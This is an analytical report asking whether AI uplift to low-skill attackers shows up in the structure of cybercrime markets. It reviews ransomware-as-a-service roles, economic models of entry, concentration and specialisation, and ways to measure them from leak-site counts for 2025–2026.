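# Cybercrime market structure as evidence of AI uplift to low-skill attackers

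## How cybercrime is organised and what AI uplift means

Cybercrime for profit is a trade, with suppliers, customers and going rates. Its best-documented branch is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. They usually also threaten to publish data they have copied. AI uplift is the increase in what a person can do with artificial intelligence, compared with the best they could do without it. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, policymakers have worried about uplift to low-skill attackers, meaning people who cannot build or adapt attack tools and rely on those made by others. If AI now lets such people commit crimes that were beyond them, the effect might be visible in the structure of criminal markets: how many groups there are, how evenly they share the business, and how they divide the work.

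### One attack, several businesses

In March 2026 a court in Indiana sentenced Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, to 81 months in prison for his part in dozens of ransomware attacks on American organisations. Volkov was an initial access broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (2026), he found weaknesses in companies' systems, worked out how to get in, and sold that access to other criminals, including the Yanluowang ransomware group.

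*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, describes how brokers work. They buy stolen passwords in bulk or scan the internet for devices with known flaws. They pick out likely businesses, test that the access works, look up each company's size and value in commercial records, and resell the best entries for thousands of dollars each. Suppliers rent them password-stealing malware for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. Volkov charged less, up to $1,000 per network plus a percentage of the ransom, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Two victims paid about $1.5 million in total, and he received more than $256,000 of it, roughly a sixth.

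The broker's customer is often an affiliate, a criminal who attacks victims with somebody else's ransomware and keeps most of the ransom. The affiliate uses the purchased access to take control of as much of the network as possible, then copies valuable data and encrypts the victim's files. Much of the software used in these attacks is legitimate and was made for system administrators and security testers.

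In ransomware-as-a-service, the most common arrangement, an operator supplies ransomware to affiliates through a web portal where they can generate their own version of the program. The operator also gives them a private channel for talking to victims and space on a leak site, a website where the group names its victims and publishes their data if they refuse to pay. The operator typically takes no part in the break-in. After an affiliate attacked Royal Mail, the British postal company, with LockBit ransomware, the LockBit group denied responsibility until it had worked out which affiliate had done it. The NCSC reported in 2023 that operators had until recently taken about 45% of each ransom and that competition was pushing their share down. Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80% to 85%, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), a yearly review of online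 crime by Europol, the EU police agency.

Some groups also bring in a negotiator, who takes over after the break-in to push the payment up. Bitdefender's *Understanding the Roles in the Ransomware as a Service Ecosystem* describes many such specialists as freelancers who work for several groups. Since August 2025, an operator called DragonForce has sold a related service that analyses an affiliate's stolen data and prepares call scripts and draft letters to pressure the victim. Its fee can exceed 20% of the ransom.

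The money arrives as cryptocurrency, and a launderer has to turn it into something the criminals can spend. Laundering services split payments, mix them with other people's and pass them through a chain of exchanges. In November 2025, police closed one of these services, Cryptomixer, which had mixed more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin since 2016.

Not every group buys all of this from others. Conti, a large Russian-speaking gang that broke up in 2022, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission and supplied the access and tools itself. Europol also describes closed groups, such as Cl0p, whose members write their own malware and have probably worked together for years.

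Many of the tasks in a ransomware attack need little technical skill or can be bought. The NCSC considers scanning for vulnerable devices easy to set up, and describes writing ransomware as "not technically challenging from a coding perspective". The source code of one strain, Dharma, was on sale for as little as $2,000. Other specialists will disguise malware from antivirus software for a fee. Finding new software flaws is difficult and expensive, but criminals seldom need to, because so many organisations are slow to fix old ones. The affiliate does the demanding part, which is getting from one stolen login to control of a company's whole network. The NCSC says affiliates receive the larger share of the ransom because of their skill and because they do more of the work. Negotiating and laundering the ransom depend more on language and contacts than on programming.

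Because people move between groups so often, the name on a leak site is weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Europol distinguishes a ransomware brand, the name that criminals adopt, from a ransomware family, a set of programs that share code. In a rebrand, existing criminals return under a new name, often after police attention. Europol counted more than 120 active brands in 2025. Many were short-lived, and the same administrators and affiliates were behind several of them. Europol links three prominent brands, Qilin, Akira and Black Basta, to the defunct Conti. Leak sites also leave out victims who paid, and some groups have no site.

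### From hackers to services

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces the origins of cybercrime-as-a-service, in which specialists sell or rent attack tools, access and support to other criminals, back to the 1980s. At that time a tiny number of fairly skilled enthusiasts met on electronic bulletin boards, wrote their own tools and broke into company and government networks, often with surprising success. The early web brought many newcomers. Experienced hackers called them "skids", short for script kiddies, because they began by running other people's programs with little understanding of how they worked. Those programs were awkward to use, so a secondary market developed in helping customers configure them. Eventually it became more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service.

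Cybercrime services came to be priced like ordinary commodities. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) repeats rates from earlier research of $100 to $500 to send a million spam emails and $25 to $50 for a million email addresses.

Ransomware developed within this market. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that new technology had little to do with its development. The attacks of the late 2010s relied on many elements that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. The new elements were commercial: criminals switched from individuals to organisations that could afford large ransoms, specialised in one part of the job, took payment in cryptocurrency, and built brands so that victims would trust them to keep a bargain.

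So beginners had plenty of tools to choose from before chatbots could write code. Phobos, a long-standing ransomware service, let customers tailor a campaign with minimal technical expertise. Conti's code and LockBit 3.0 had both leaked, and any criminal could reuse either. Tom Tugendhat, then Britain's security minister, wrote in the foreword to the NCSC paper that, because of ransomware-as-a-service, causing havoc no longer took advanced knowledge of computing. Three years later Europol wrote that AI tools let cybercriminals lower the barrier to entry. Both statements may be true, but rented tools had already lowered that barrier, so there was less of it left for AI to remove.

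### Uplift compared with what

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for experiments on AI and human performance, collects conflicting definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, define uplift as any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, described uplift studies as research into how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. OpenAI has used the word for improvement between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

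The definition that fits crime best comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and express it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is people's performance with AI, and H is their performance without it but with search engines, documentation and whatever else they would normally have. A ratio of 1 means that AI added nothing, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny.

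Uplift depends heavily on the baseline H, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2 in 100 beginners could break into a practice network with only a search engine, 20 with a rented criminal kit, and 24 with the kit and a chatbot. The uplift is 12 measured against the search engine but only 1.2 measured against the kit. The smaller figure applies to a beginner who can rent the kit, and renting is not expensive. Access to LockBit's September 2025 release cost about $500. The baseline for low-skill attackers should therefore include the black market, which a university laboratory can hardly supply to its control group. U also doesn't show the starting point, so a rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 gives the same U as a rise from 100 to 500, despite a very different number of victims.

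An experienced programmer who uses AI to finish a job in half the time also gets uplift, but that kind of uplift doesn't bring new people into crime. A claim about uplift to low-skill attackers has to be about people who could not have done the job by renting or copying tools or by asking others for help.

### Use, uplift and the amount of crime

There is plenty of evidence that criminals use AI, but it proves little about uplift. In leaked internal chats, members of the Black Basta ransomware group discussed using ChatGPT for phishing messages, debugging and checking stolen email addresses. RUSI likens this to how any software developer or project manager uses ChatGPT. The group was already capable, and these uses don't show that the tool let it do anything new.

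To show that AI gave someone uplift, one has to know what that person would have managed without it, and how much time, effort or money that would have taken. Public accounts of AI-assisted crime often leave this out. Hughes and colleagues also note that a single striking case may be an experiment that never leads to large-scale harm.

AI could make attackers more capable without increasing the amount of crime, because ability may not be what limits the number of attacks. Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals are not short of victims to break into. When Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, it took data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, and there were signs that the group struggled to manage so many. If negotiation and cashing out are the bottleneck, better code will not produce many more ransoms. That seems right for an established gang with more victims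 than it can handle, but it is less convincing for the beginners this section is concerned with, who have no victims yet.

The market can also change while the amount of crime stays the same. If an affiliate stops renting ransomware and has an AI model write some instead, the number of attacks may not change, but an operator has lost a customer and there is a new ransomware name to count. Conversely, crime can rise without any newcomers if experienced gangs use AI to work faster.

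### Reading uplift from the shape of a market

If AI lowers the skill that a crime requires, people who lacked that skill can take part, and existing criminals need fewer specialists. Both effects should change the structure of criminal markets, so someone who observed such a change might infer that AI uplift caused it. That is the inference to be tested. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical version called "vibercrime", after "vibe coding", the practice of writing software by describing it to a chatbot. In this scenario, coding assistants lower the barrier enough to bring in more people, who produce a glut of poor tools that they do not understand. When Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums, however, they found little sign that AI had yet enabled novices to take part.

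Inferring causes from the structure of the cybercrime market is difficult. Europol lists new technology, including AI tools that assemble code, among the reasons for the growing number of ransomware brands. It also lists rivalry between criminals, the after-effects of police operations, and the abundance of leaked ransomware code. Any of the last three could increase the number of names on leak sites even without chatbots.

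The attempt is still worth making, because the more direct methods have large gaps. Criminals do not sign up for experiments, and no ethics board would let researchers have volunteers commit real crimes, so experimenters set safe substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that performance on these tasks does not always predict performance in real attacks. AI companies can watch for misuse on their own services, but they cannot see a competitor's users or a model that runs on a criminal's own computer, and Hughes and colleagues note that the companies generally do not release the data behind their reports. Anyone can count the victims listed on leak sites, which include a group's victims whichever AI model it used, if any.

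This report first describes how AI uplift should affect the number, size and specialisation of criminal groups, and how to measure each. It then covers rival explanations for such changes (leaked toolkits, takedowns and falling profits) and research designs that could separate their effects from those of AI. It also reviews evidence about individuals from controlled experiments, criminal forums and documented cases, which makes the ransomware figures from 2024 to 2026 easier to interpret.

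## What AI uplift should do to entry, concentration and specialisation

The prediction that AI uplift brings more people into cybercrime holds only under certain conditions, and predictions about how the newcomers would divide the work and the money are even less certain. A small model with invented numbers helps show which predictions follow from uplift alone and which depend on further assumptions.

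### When skill is the barrier

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people who would commit a certain cybercrime if they could, skill follows a normal curve, with most people near the average and few at either extreme. Skill is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread around an average. The crime is hard enough that only people more than 2 standard deviations above the average can do it, which is about 2.28% of the population, or 2,280 people.

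Now suppose an AI model makes up for 0.2 standard deviations of skill. Anyone above 1.8 can then do what used to take 2, and about 3,590 people qualify, 58% more than before. For an uplift of u, the number who qualify is

N = 100,000 × (1 − Φ(2 − u))

where Φ(x) is the share of people whose skill is below x. The uplift here is an amount of added skill, not the ratio U of performance with and without AI. A small uplift has a large effect because a normal curve thins out quickly in its tail: the narrow strip just below the bar holds more than half as many people as the whole region above it.

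The effect also depends on how much skill the crime takes. If it takes a skill of 3, the same uplift raises the number by 89%, from 135 to about 255. If it takes a skill of 1, the number rises by 34%, from about 15,900 to 21,200. An AI model that helped equally with every crime would therefore cause the largest percentage growth in the most difficult crimes, but bring the most people into the easiest ones. This pattern would not appear if AI helped less with difficult crimes, which may well be the case.

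The newcomers number about 1,310, more than a third of the enlarged trade, and all have a skill between 1.8 and 2, lower than that of any established criminal. They should earn less and give up sooner than established criminals, so average survival should fall as entry rises.

The model assumes that AI helps everyone by the same amount. If it helps only people who already clear the bar, no one new enters, and the same 2,280 criminals get more done. Hughes and colleagues lean towards this view, based on what criminals write on forums. Defenders can also use AI. If their tools raised the bar by 0.1 while criminals' tools lowered it by 0.2, about 2,870 people would qualify, a rise of 26%.

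The share of able people who are willing to commit the crime doesn't affect the percentage rise, provided that share stays constant. If it were one in a hundred, the numbers would be 23 and 36, still a rise of 58%. But willingness can change without any uplift. Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 Microsoft Research paper, that defenders recruit their own opponents by publicising exaggerated estimates of what cybercrime pays. Stories about chatbots that turn anyone into a hacker could also draw people into cybercrime, even if the chatbots were no use.

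The formula doesn't depend on the source of the uplift. If a leaked ransomware builder made up for the same 0.2 standard deviations of skill as the AI model, the number who qualify would still be 3,590. We therefore cannot tell from a count of new criminals whether AI or the builder was the cause.

If AI and the leaked builder both arrive and their effects add up, the bar falls to 1.6 and about 5,480 people qualify. The second to arrive appears to bring in more people than the first (1,890 against 1,310), although the two are equally strong. Their effects may instead overlap. If both supply the same missing ability, such as writing encryption code, a criminal who has one gains nothing from the other, and the total stays at 3,590.

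### When something else is the barrier

The number of active criminals is the smaller of two numbers: the people with the skill and the criminals whose proceeds trustworthy launderers can handle. Suppose launderers can serve only 2,000 criminals, and the uplift raises the number of people with the skill from 2,280 to 3,590. The number of active criminals stays at 2,000. If launderers could serve 3,000, the uplift would raise the number of active criminals by 32%, from 2,280 to 3,000, and then have no further effect. Launderers' fees should rise in both cases, because more people compete for the same service, and in the first case higher fees may be the only visible sign of the uplift.

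Skill and laundering are two of many possible limits. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares cybercrime to starting a technology company and sets out six elements that decide whether a new crime succeeds. Certain preconditions must exist, such as a way to take payment. Criminals must then overcome barriers to entry and find a way to scale up. Bottlenecks may slow them down, and defenders may stop them. Eventually saturation limits growth, for example when too many criminals compete for the same resources.

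The threshold model covers only barriers to entry, but AI could also affect other constraints, with different effects on the market. A chatbot that negotiated with victims in fluent English would ease a bottleneck for gangs that already have victims, so existing gangs would grow and few new ones would appear. If saturation is the limit, more entry would mean less money for each criminal.

The same framework gives another reason to expect newcomers to fail. A malware gang cannot raise venture capital and has to fund new products from its own profits, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog by Cambridge researchers. Even if AI gives a beginner the necessary skills, they still need money to live on until the first victim pays.

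Lyne and MacColl, who argue in the RUSI commentary that ransomware gangs are not short of victims, also doubt that criminals will adopt a tool just because it is better. They say criminals generally stick with what works and innovate when an old source of income dries up. Making money from stolen data has been harder than finding victims. Ransomware groups copy entire databases with automated scripts but lack the staff, knowledge and English to find the valuable parts. Lyne and MacColl therefore expect AI to matter most after the break-in. They cite FulcrumSec, a group that used a language model to search stolen data for material to use against the victim in negotiations. If this works, victims may pay more without any increase in the number of groups.

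Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, lend some support to the idea that skill matters less than people suppose. They observe that most cybercrimes are run-of-the-mill, but almost all are reported as sophisticated attacks because there are incentives to describe them that way. The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks, since Ben Collier co-authored this paper, *Silicon den* and the forum study by Hughes and colleagues.

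The RUSI argument also relies on the history of gangs that succeeded. All of them had enough skill to start, so their history can't show how many would-be criminals gave up because they lacked it. If criminals do adopt new tools mainly when profits fall, AI use would rise as profits fell, and an observer could easily credit AI with changes that the loss of income caused.

### Making a step or buying it

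Uplift may also change how criminals divide the work. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies employ people when doing so is cheaper than buying each piece of work on the market. Buying has its own costs, because someone has to find a supplier, agree terms and bear the risk of a bad bargain.

For criminals the risk of a bad bargain is enormous. Herley and Florêncio studied what researchers had reported about the open chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and phishing kits in the 2000s. Cheats, known as rippers, took payment and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio called the resulting loss a "ripper tax" and illustrated how high it could be. Suppose fraud on a stolen card would bring in $350, but banks stop 90% of it, leaving $35. Cards sell for $3.50, and a buyer wants to double his money, so he has to collect $7 on average for each card he buys. If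 a fraction q of the cards are worthless, then

35 × (1 − q) = 7

and q is 0.8. Four out of five cards are worthless, and each one that works has really cost the buyer $17.50. These are round numbers chosen for the example, and none of the market studies they reviewed had confirmed a single sale. Still, the gap between what stolen cards cost and what they could yield does need some explanation.

A criminal should buy a step if a working version costs less than doing it himself. In an invented example, a beginner needs to disguise some malware from antivirus software, and specialists charge $60 for this. One seller in four is a cheat, so a working copy costs $80 on average. Doing it himself would take 10 hours, and he values his time at $10 an hour, so it would cost him $100 and he buys. If an AI model cuts the work to 5 hours, the cost falls to $50 and he does it himself. The specialist loses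 a customer, and one person now does what two people did before.

But the specialist can use AI too. If it lets him cut his price to $30, a working copy costs $40, and the beginner keeps buying. So AI reduces specialisation only where it saves the buyer more than it saves the seller. Copying a free script that already works is often cheaper still, and Hughes and colleagues note that using AI may cost more than using these older tools.

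Some jobs are more likely than others to move in-house. *Crime is boring* describes how cybercrime has become industrialised, with tedious maintenance and infrastructure jobs going to poorly paid contractors. A language model might do much of this work, along with translation and replies to victims. It is much less able to replace a launderer, who needs contacts and must be trusted with the money. Specialisation could therefore fall in routine, text-based work and stay the same in laundering, so an average across all steps might hide the difference.

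AI may also create new specialists. Lyne and MacColl suggest that analysing stolen data with AI could become a separate service, and DragonForce's analysis service for affiliates shows there are buyers for something similar. In March 2026 a marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to sell data stolen in ransomware attacks, which gives criminals another reason to sort through what they have taken.

Other specialists sell access to AI itself. According to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, researchers at the security company ThreatDown examined the online shops behind four criminal AI tools, including WormGPT and Xanthorox. They found that the sellers rent capacity from legitimate technology companies and resell it, rather than building their own models. Reselling AI access is a new job in the criminal economy, but it doesn't take much skill to enter,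 and a buyer who finds out where the model comes from can try going to the provider directly.

New services of this kind could also increase entry. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues), a study of anonymous online markets, makes the general point that when suppliers sell parts of a crime as standard products, aspiring criminals can outsource those parts and face lower barriers. More entry can therefore come with less specialisation, if AI lets beginners work alone, or with more, if beginners need a new kind of supplier.

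### More criminals and fewer suppliers

Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, argue that AI could increase both the number of criminals and market concentration, though one might expect more criminals to make a market less concentrated. Their article, published in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, is a position paper with no data, and they leave formal mathematical models to future work.

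Garg and Dev argue that AI makes cybercrime easier by reducing the expertise required, and more rewarding by improving attacks such as phishing, so more people take it up and existing groups branch out into new crimes. AI then helps groups bring work in-house, which they call vertical integration, much as computers reduced the need for typists. In their account, competition then eliminates the less reliable suppliers, leaving a few large "mobs" that sell a full range of AI-based tools and infrastructure. Most criminals remain in smaller, more specialised "gangs" that buy from the mobs.

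Entry and concentration can rise together because entry rises among attackers while concentration rises among suppliers. A count of names on leak sites could therefore fail to show the change at all, because a thousand new affiliates working for one ransomware operator would add no new name.

Garg and Dev base the integration and competition steps on Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, an economic analysis of systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. Varian supposes that each person i chooses an effort x at a cost c per unit, and gains v if the system works. The expected payoff to that person is

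P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where P is the probability that the system works and F combines everyone's efforts. With a single city wall whose strength depends on all the builders' work, F is the sum of their efforts. If attackers come over the lowest point of the wall, F is the smallest effort, the "weakest link". If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, F is the largest effort, the "best shot".

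Garg and Dev treat a ransomware service as a weakest-link system. One supplier provides the phishing, another the malware and a third the customer service, and the service is only as reliable as its worst supplier. They say that adding suppliers makes the service less reliable, so groups will want to absorb their suppliers.

Varian's result is narrower than that. Reliability falls with numbers when people's costs of effort differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high cost, and that person sets the level for everyone. When people are identical, the number makes no difference. If AI helps weak suppliers most, as the claim that it lowers skill requirements suggests, suppliers become more alike and the weakest-link reason for integration weakens. If it mainly helps strong suppliers, the gap widens and integration looks more attractive, but then AI does little for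 beginners. Garg and Dev's weakest-link argument requires AI to help beginners and make integration more attractive at the same time. Their comparison with typists avoids this problem because it rests on the cost of doing the work in-house.

The competition step uses the best-shot case, which fits less well. In Varian's city, the highest wall protects everyone, so people who build lower walls can free-ride. Rival ransomware sellers share no such benefit, because a customer with a bad product gains nothing from the existence of a good one. Garg and Dev describe ordinary competition, in which customers leave the worse sellers. They state that this requires products at the same price and buyers who know as much about quality as sellers do.

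Herley and Florêncio argue that buyers in criminal markets know far less than sellers, and they apply George Akerlof's theory of "lemons", the American slang for bad used cars. Suppose the quality of a product ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Sellers will accept any price above q for a product of quality q, and buyers would pay up to 1.5q. If buyers cannot see quality, then at any price p only products of quality p or less are on offer, with an average quality of p/2. Buyers will pay up to 1.5 times that average, or 0.75p, which is less than p, so nothing sells. Good sellers leave such a market, whereas Garg and Dev argue that they take it over.

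Herley and Florêncio described chat channels where a known cheat could switch nicknames, but today's criminals have better ways of establishing trust. Lusthaus (2025, *Harvard National Security Journal*) cites DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya, as examples of criminals working together successfully on a larger scale. Ransomware groups also build brands, but brands don't determine whether the market becomes more concentrated. Buyers who can't judge quality may choose a famous name, which favours large suppliers, or deal only with people they already know, which splits the market into small closed circles.

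AI could help buyers look for hidden code in programs they have bought, but it could also help dishonest sellers produce convincing shops and false customer histories.

The final pattern Garg and Dev predict, a few strong organisations above a mass of small ones, is also older than generative AI. Herley and Florêncio described a two-tier underground economy in 2009. Organised gangs avoided the ripper tax and probably took most of the profits, and one gang, Rockphish, reportedly carried out about half of all phishing attacks. Newcomers without skills or allies traded in the lower tier. To move up, they had to offer the gangs something not easily available elsewhere, and an ability that anyone can get from a chatbot is unlikely to qualify. Finding this pattern today would therefore be little evidence of AI's effect unless the gap between the tiers had changed.

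### Vibercrime and the gang in a box

Hughes and colleagues describe two hypothetical futures that mark the limits of what AI might do to cybercrime. The smaller change is vibercrime, an influx of beginners with poor tools. Skilled criminals would work a little faster but lose some of that gain to checking the AI's code. The glut of poor tools should lower the price of simple tools and shorten the average life of a new criminal business.

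The effect on specialisation is less clear. Hughes and colleagues say that the organisation of the criminal economy would stay largely the same, but they expect a drastic reduction in the staff needed to start and expand a criminal business. With fewer staff, each person would do more of the steps and so specialise less. But they also suggest that one skilled programmer could maintain many more projects and work for several groups, which is a familiar kind of specialisation.

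Hughes and colleagues call the larger change the "stand-alone complex", after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, and compare its scale to the original rise of cybercrime-as-a-service. In this scenario, someone packages the services that criminals now buy separately into a largely autonomous "crime gang in a box" and sells it as a source of passive income. An individual could then run what now takes a gang, though some human labour would still be needed because the tools would be unreliable and defenders would keep responding.

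Buyers of the box hardly need to specialise, but its maker's business depends entirely on specialisation. Entry should rise sharply at first, while the box is new and works. Buyers would then all need the same infected computers and servers, and Hughes and colleagues expect competition over these to lead to conflict. Concentration depends on how easy the box is to copy. A maker whose product nobody else can match could supply most of the market, but a leaked copy would quickly end that dominance.

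### What each position predicts

There is no agreement on whether AI uplift should raise or lower concentration, because it could do either. Suppose the ten largest groups claim 700 of 1,000 victims, or 70%, and fifty new groups then appear with two victims each. If nothing else changes, the top ten's share falls to 64%. If the same AI tools also let the top ten attack 50% more victims, their share rises to 72% despite the newcomers. The direction of the change depends on whether AI helps beginners more than it helps established gangs, which is also the main disagreement about uplift itself.

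The table gives the expected direction of change in each part of the market. An asterisk marks an inference that goes beyond what the source argues. "Prices" means the prices of criminal services, and "survival" means how long newcomers last.

| Position | Entry | Concentration | Specialisation | Prices | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill threshold, with skill as the limit | Up | Unclear | No prediction | No prediction | Down |
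| Skill threshold, with cashing out as the limit | No change | No change | No prediction | Laundering fees up | No prediction |
| Make or buy: AI replaces suppliers | Up | Unclear | Down | Down for the steps replaced | Unclear |
| Make or buy: AI creates new suppliers | Up | Unclear | Up | Down for the steps AI makes cheaper | Unclear |
| Garg and Dev | Up | Up, among suppliers | Down | No prediction | Down for less reliable suppliers |
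| Herley and Florêncio, two-tier market | Up in the lower tier* | Little change* | Little change* | Down for goods that are easy to get* | Down* |
| Hughes and colleagues, vibercrime | Up | Unclear | Little change, or down | Down for simple tools* | Down* |
| Hughes and colleagues, stand-alone complex | Up* | Unclear | Down for attackers, up for makers* | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anderson and colleagues, six elements | Up only if AI eases the binding limit* | Unclear | No prediction | No prediction | Down if the market is saturated* |
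| RUSI | Little change* | Little change* | Up, in data analysis | No prediction | No prediction |

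## How to measure entry, concentration and specialisation

Most published figures used to track changes in entry, concentration and specialisation come from leak sites. Security companies copy the posts, record which group named which victim and when, and count them.

### Concentration

Suppose n groups post V victims in some period, and group i posts vᵢ of them. Its percentage share is sᵢ = 100 × vᵢ / V. If we rank the groups from largest to smallest, then

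top-10 share = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀

This is easy to calculate, and a few missing small groups barely change it. But it takes no account of how the ten leaders divide their victims. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for ordinary markets, does:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large groups far more weight. A group with 20% of victims adds 400 points and one with 2% adds 4. If one group has everything, the index is 10,000. Since the index is hard to picture, it helps to convert it:

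effective number of groups = 10,000 / HHI

The effective number of groups is the number of equal-sized groups that would give the same concentration. Five groups with 20% each have an HHI of 2,000 and an effective number of 5.

*The State of Ransomware* (2026), a quarterly report from the research arm of the security company Check Point, has enough detail to estimate how many victims each of the top ten groups had in the first quarter of 2026. Check Point counted 2,122 victims and 71 groups, and put the top-10 share at 71.1%, or about 1,509 victims. The report gives counts for seven of the ten, including 338 for Qilin. The total without Cl0p was 1,995, so Cl0p had 127. Qilin, Akira, The Gentlemen and LockBit together had 41% of all victims, so Akira had about 203. Subtracting these nine counts from 1,509 leaves about 128 for the remaining group. This was probably INC Ransom, which stayed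 in the top ten throughout 2026, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The other 61 groups shared 613 victims. Qilin alone had more victims than the bottom 50 groups combined, so in the table those 50 groups have 337 victims and the eleven above them have 276, split equally within each tier.

| Group | Victims | Share (%) | Points added to HHI |
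|---|---|---|---|
| Qilin | 338 | 15.9 | 254 |
| Akira (inferred) | 203 | 9.6 | 92 |
| The Gentlemen | 166 | 7.8 | 61 |
| LockBit | 163 | 7.7 | 59 |
| INC Ransom (inferred) | 128 | 6.0 | 36 |
| Cl0p (inferred) | 127 | 6.0 | 36 |
| Play | 121 | 5.7 | 33 |
| DragonForce | 101 | 4.8 | 23 |
| Nightspire | 82 | 3.9 | 15 |
| Sinobi | 80 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Next 11 groups (assumed split) | 276 | 13.0 | 15 |
| Bottom 50 groups (assumed split) | 337 | 15.9 | 5 |

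Check Point's counts give an HHI of about 640 and an effective number of groups of about 16, though Check Point did not publish either figure. The guess about the smaller groups has little effect on these results. None of them can have had more than the tenth group's 80 victims, so even the most lopsided split of the 613 would raise the HHI only to about 720, or 14 effective groups.

Very different markets can have the same top-10 share. If the ten leaders had split their 71.1% equally, the effective number of groups would have been 19, compared with 4 if one group had held 50% and the other nine had shared the remaining 21.1%.

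If 40 new groups with two victims each then enter, the number of groups rises 56%, from 71 to 111. The top-10 share slips to 68.5% and the HHI falls from about 640 to 600, so the effective number of groups goes from roughly 16 to 17. The newcomers together add a third of a point to the HHI, but their 80 victims increase the total, which lowers the HHI by slightly reducing the existing groups' shares.

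A test for AI uplift therefore needs both the group count and the HHI. An influx of beginners with few victims each, as in the vibercrime scenario, would clearly raise the group count but barely change the HHI. If Qilin doubled its victims and every other group's total stayed the same, the count would remain at 71 and the HHI would rise to about 1,040.

All of these measures treat each name as one business, which can be wrong in either direction. If two groups with shares a and b are really one business, counting them as one adds 2ab to the HHI. Europol links both Qilin and Akira to Conti, though that falls well short of saying the same people own them. If the same people did own both, the HHI would be about 950 and the effective number 11. One name may also cover several attackers. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* (2026) found contact IDs for eight affiliates, one of them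 the administrator, in samples of The Gentlemen's ransomware.

### Entry, exit and survival

If N₀ groups are active in one period, E new groups appear in the next and X of the old ones stop posting, then

entry rate = E / N₀

exit rate = X / N₀

A third equation ties the counts together. Some groups return after a silence, and if R is their number, the count in the next period is

N₁ = N₀ + E + R − X

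For example, Pogorelec reports that 117 brands posted victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second. Of the 117, 51 had not posted in the second quarter, and 42 of those were posting for the first time. So nine had returned, 66 had posted in both quarters, and 25 of the earlier 91 had stopped. The entry rate, counting only first-time brands, was 42/91, or 46%, and the exit rate was 25/91, or 27%.

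Check Point's account of the first quarter of 2026 mixes changes over one quarter with a fall over two. It reports that 21 new names appeared and 14 groups active in the previous quarter disappeared, which should raise the count by seven, but it also reports a fall from 85 to 71. The count of 85 is from two quarters earlier, as Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) confirms.

Check Point's count for the fourth quarter of 2025 is missing. If its figures of 21 entries and 14 exits were complete, the count was 64, which looks too low. *Fewer ransomware gangs, but more victims in late 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports that ReliaQuest, another security company, counted 84 leak sites in the third quarter, almost the same as Check Point, and 77 in the fourth. If Check Point's fourth-quarter count was also near 77, then about 27 groups stopped posting, and the 14 were probably the ones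 that had closed for good. The entry rate for the following quarter was 33% if the base was 64 and 27% if it was 77. The exit rate could be anywhere from 22% to 35%.

Exit is hard to measure because a group usually stops posting without announcing that it has finished, so the researcher has to decide how long a silence counts as an exit. Rapid7's *Q2 2025 Ransomware Trends Analysis* (2025) used one quarter. Of the 76 groups active in the first quarter of 2025, 17 posted nothing in the second, an exit rate of 22%. Some of the 17 may have returned later.

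An entry rate based on names also can't distinguish beginners from veterans. The Gentlemen counted as a new group in September 2025, but its founder, known as Hastalamuerte, had been an affiliate of Qilin, and before that of Embargo, LockBit and Medusa. Hastalamuerte left Qilin over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, and the new group started with about 14,700 hacked firewall devices. A researcher looking for low-skill entrants should leave such groups out of E, but that requires knowing who is behind each name.

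How fast a new group starts posting victims is one clue to whether its members are beginners. GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) says that a new group posting many victims from the start is usually a rebrand or splinter of an established one. Most of Check Point's 21 newcomers posted fewer than ten victims, so more of them could be real beginners. They could also be experienced affiliates working alone, which is how Check Point interpreted the many small groups of 2025.

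The survival rate S(t) is the share of new groups still posting victims t months after their first. Some groups appeared too recently to have been observed for t months. The Kaplan-Meier method handles this by splitting the period into steps and multiplying together the share of groups active at the start of each step that survive it, counting only groups that researchers could observe through that step.

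Take ten invented newcomers. Four stop within three months, so 6/10 survive the first step. Two of the remaining six appeared only three months ago, which leaves four to follow further, and one of these stops before month six. Then

S(6) = 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45

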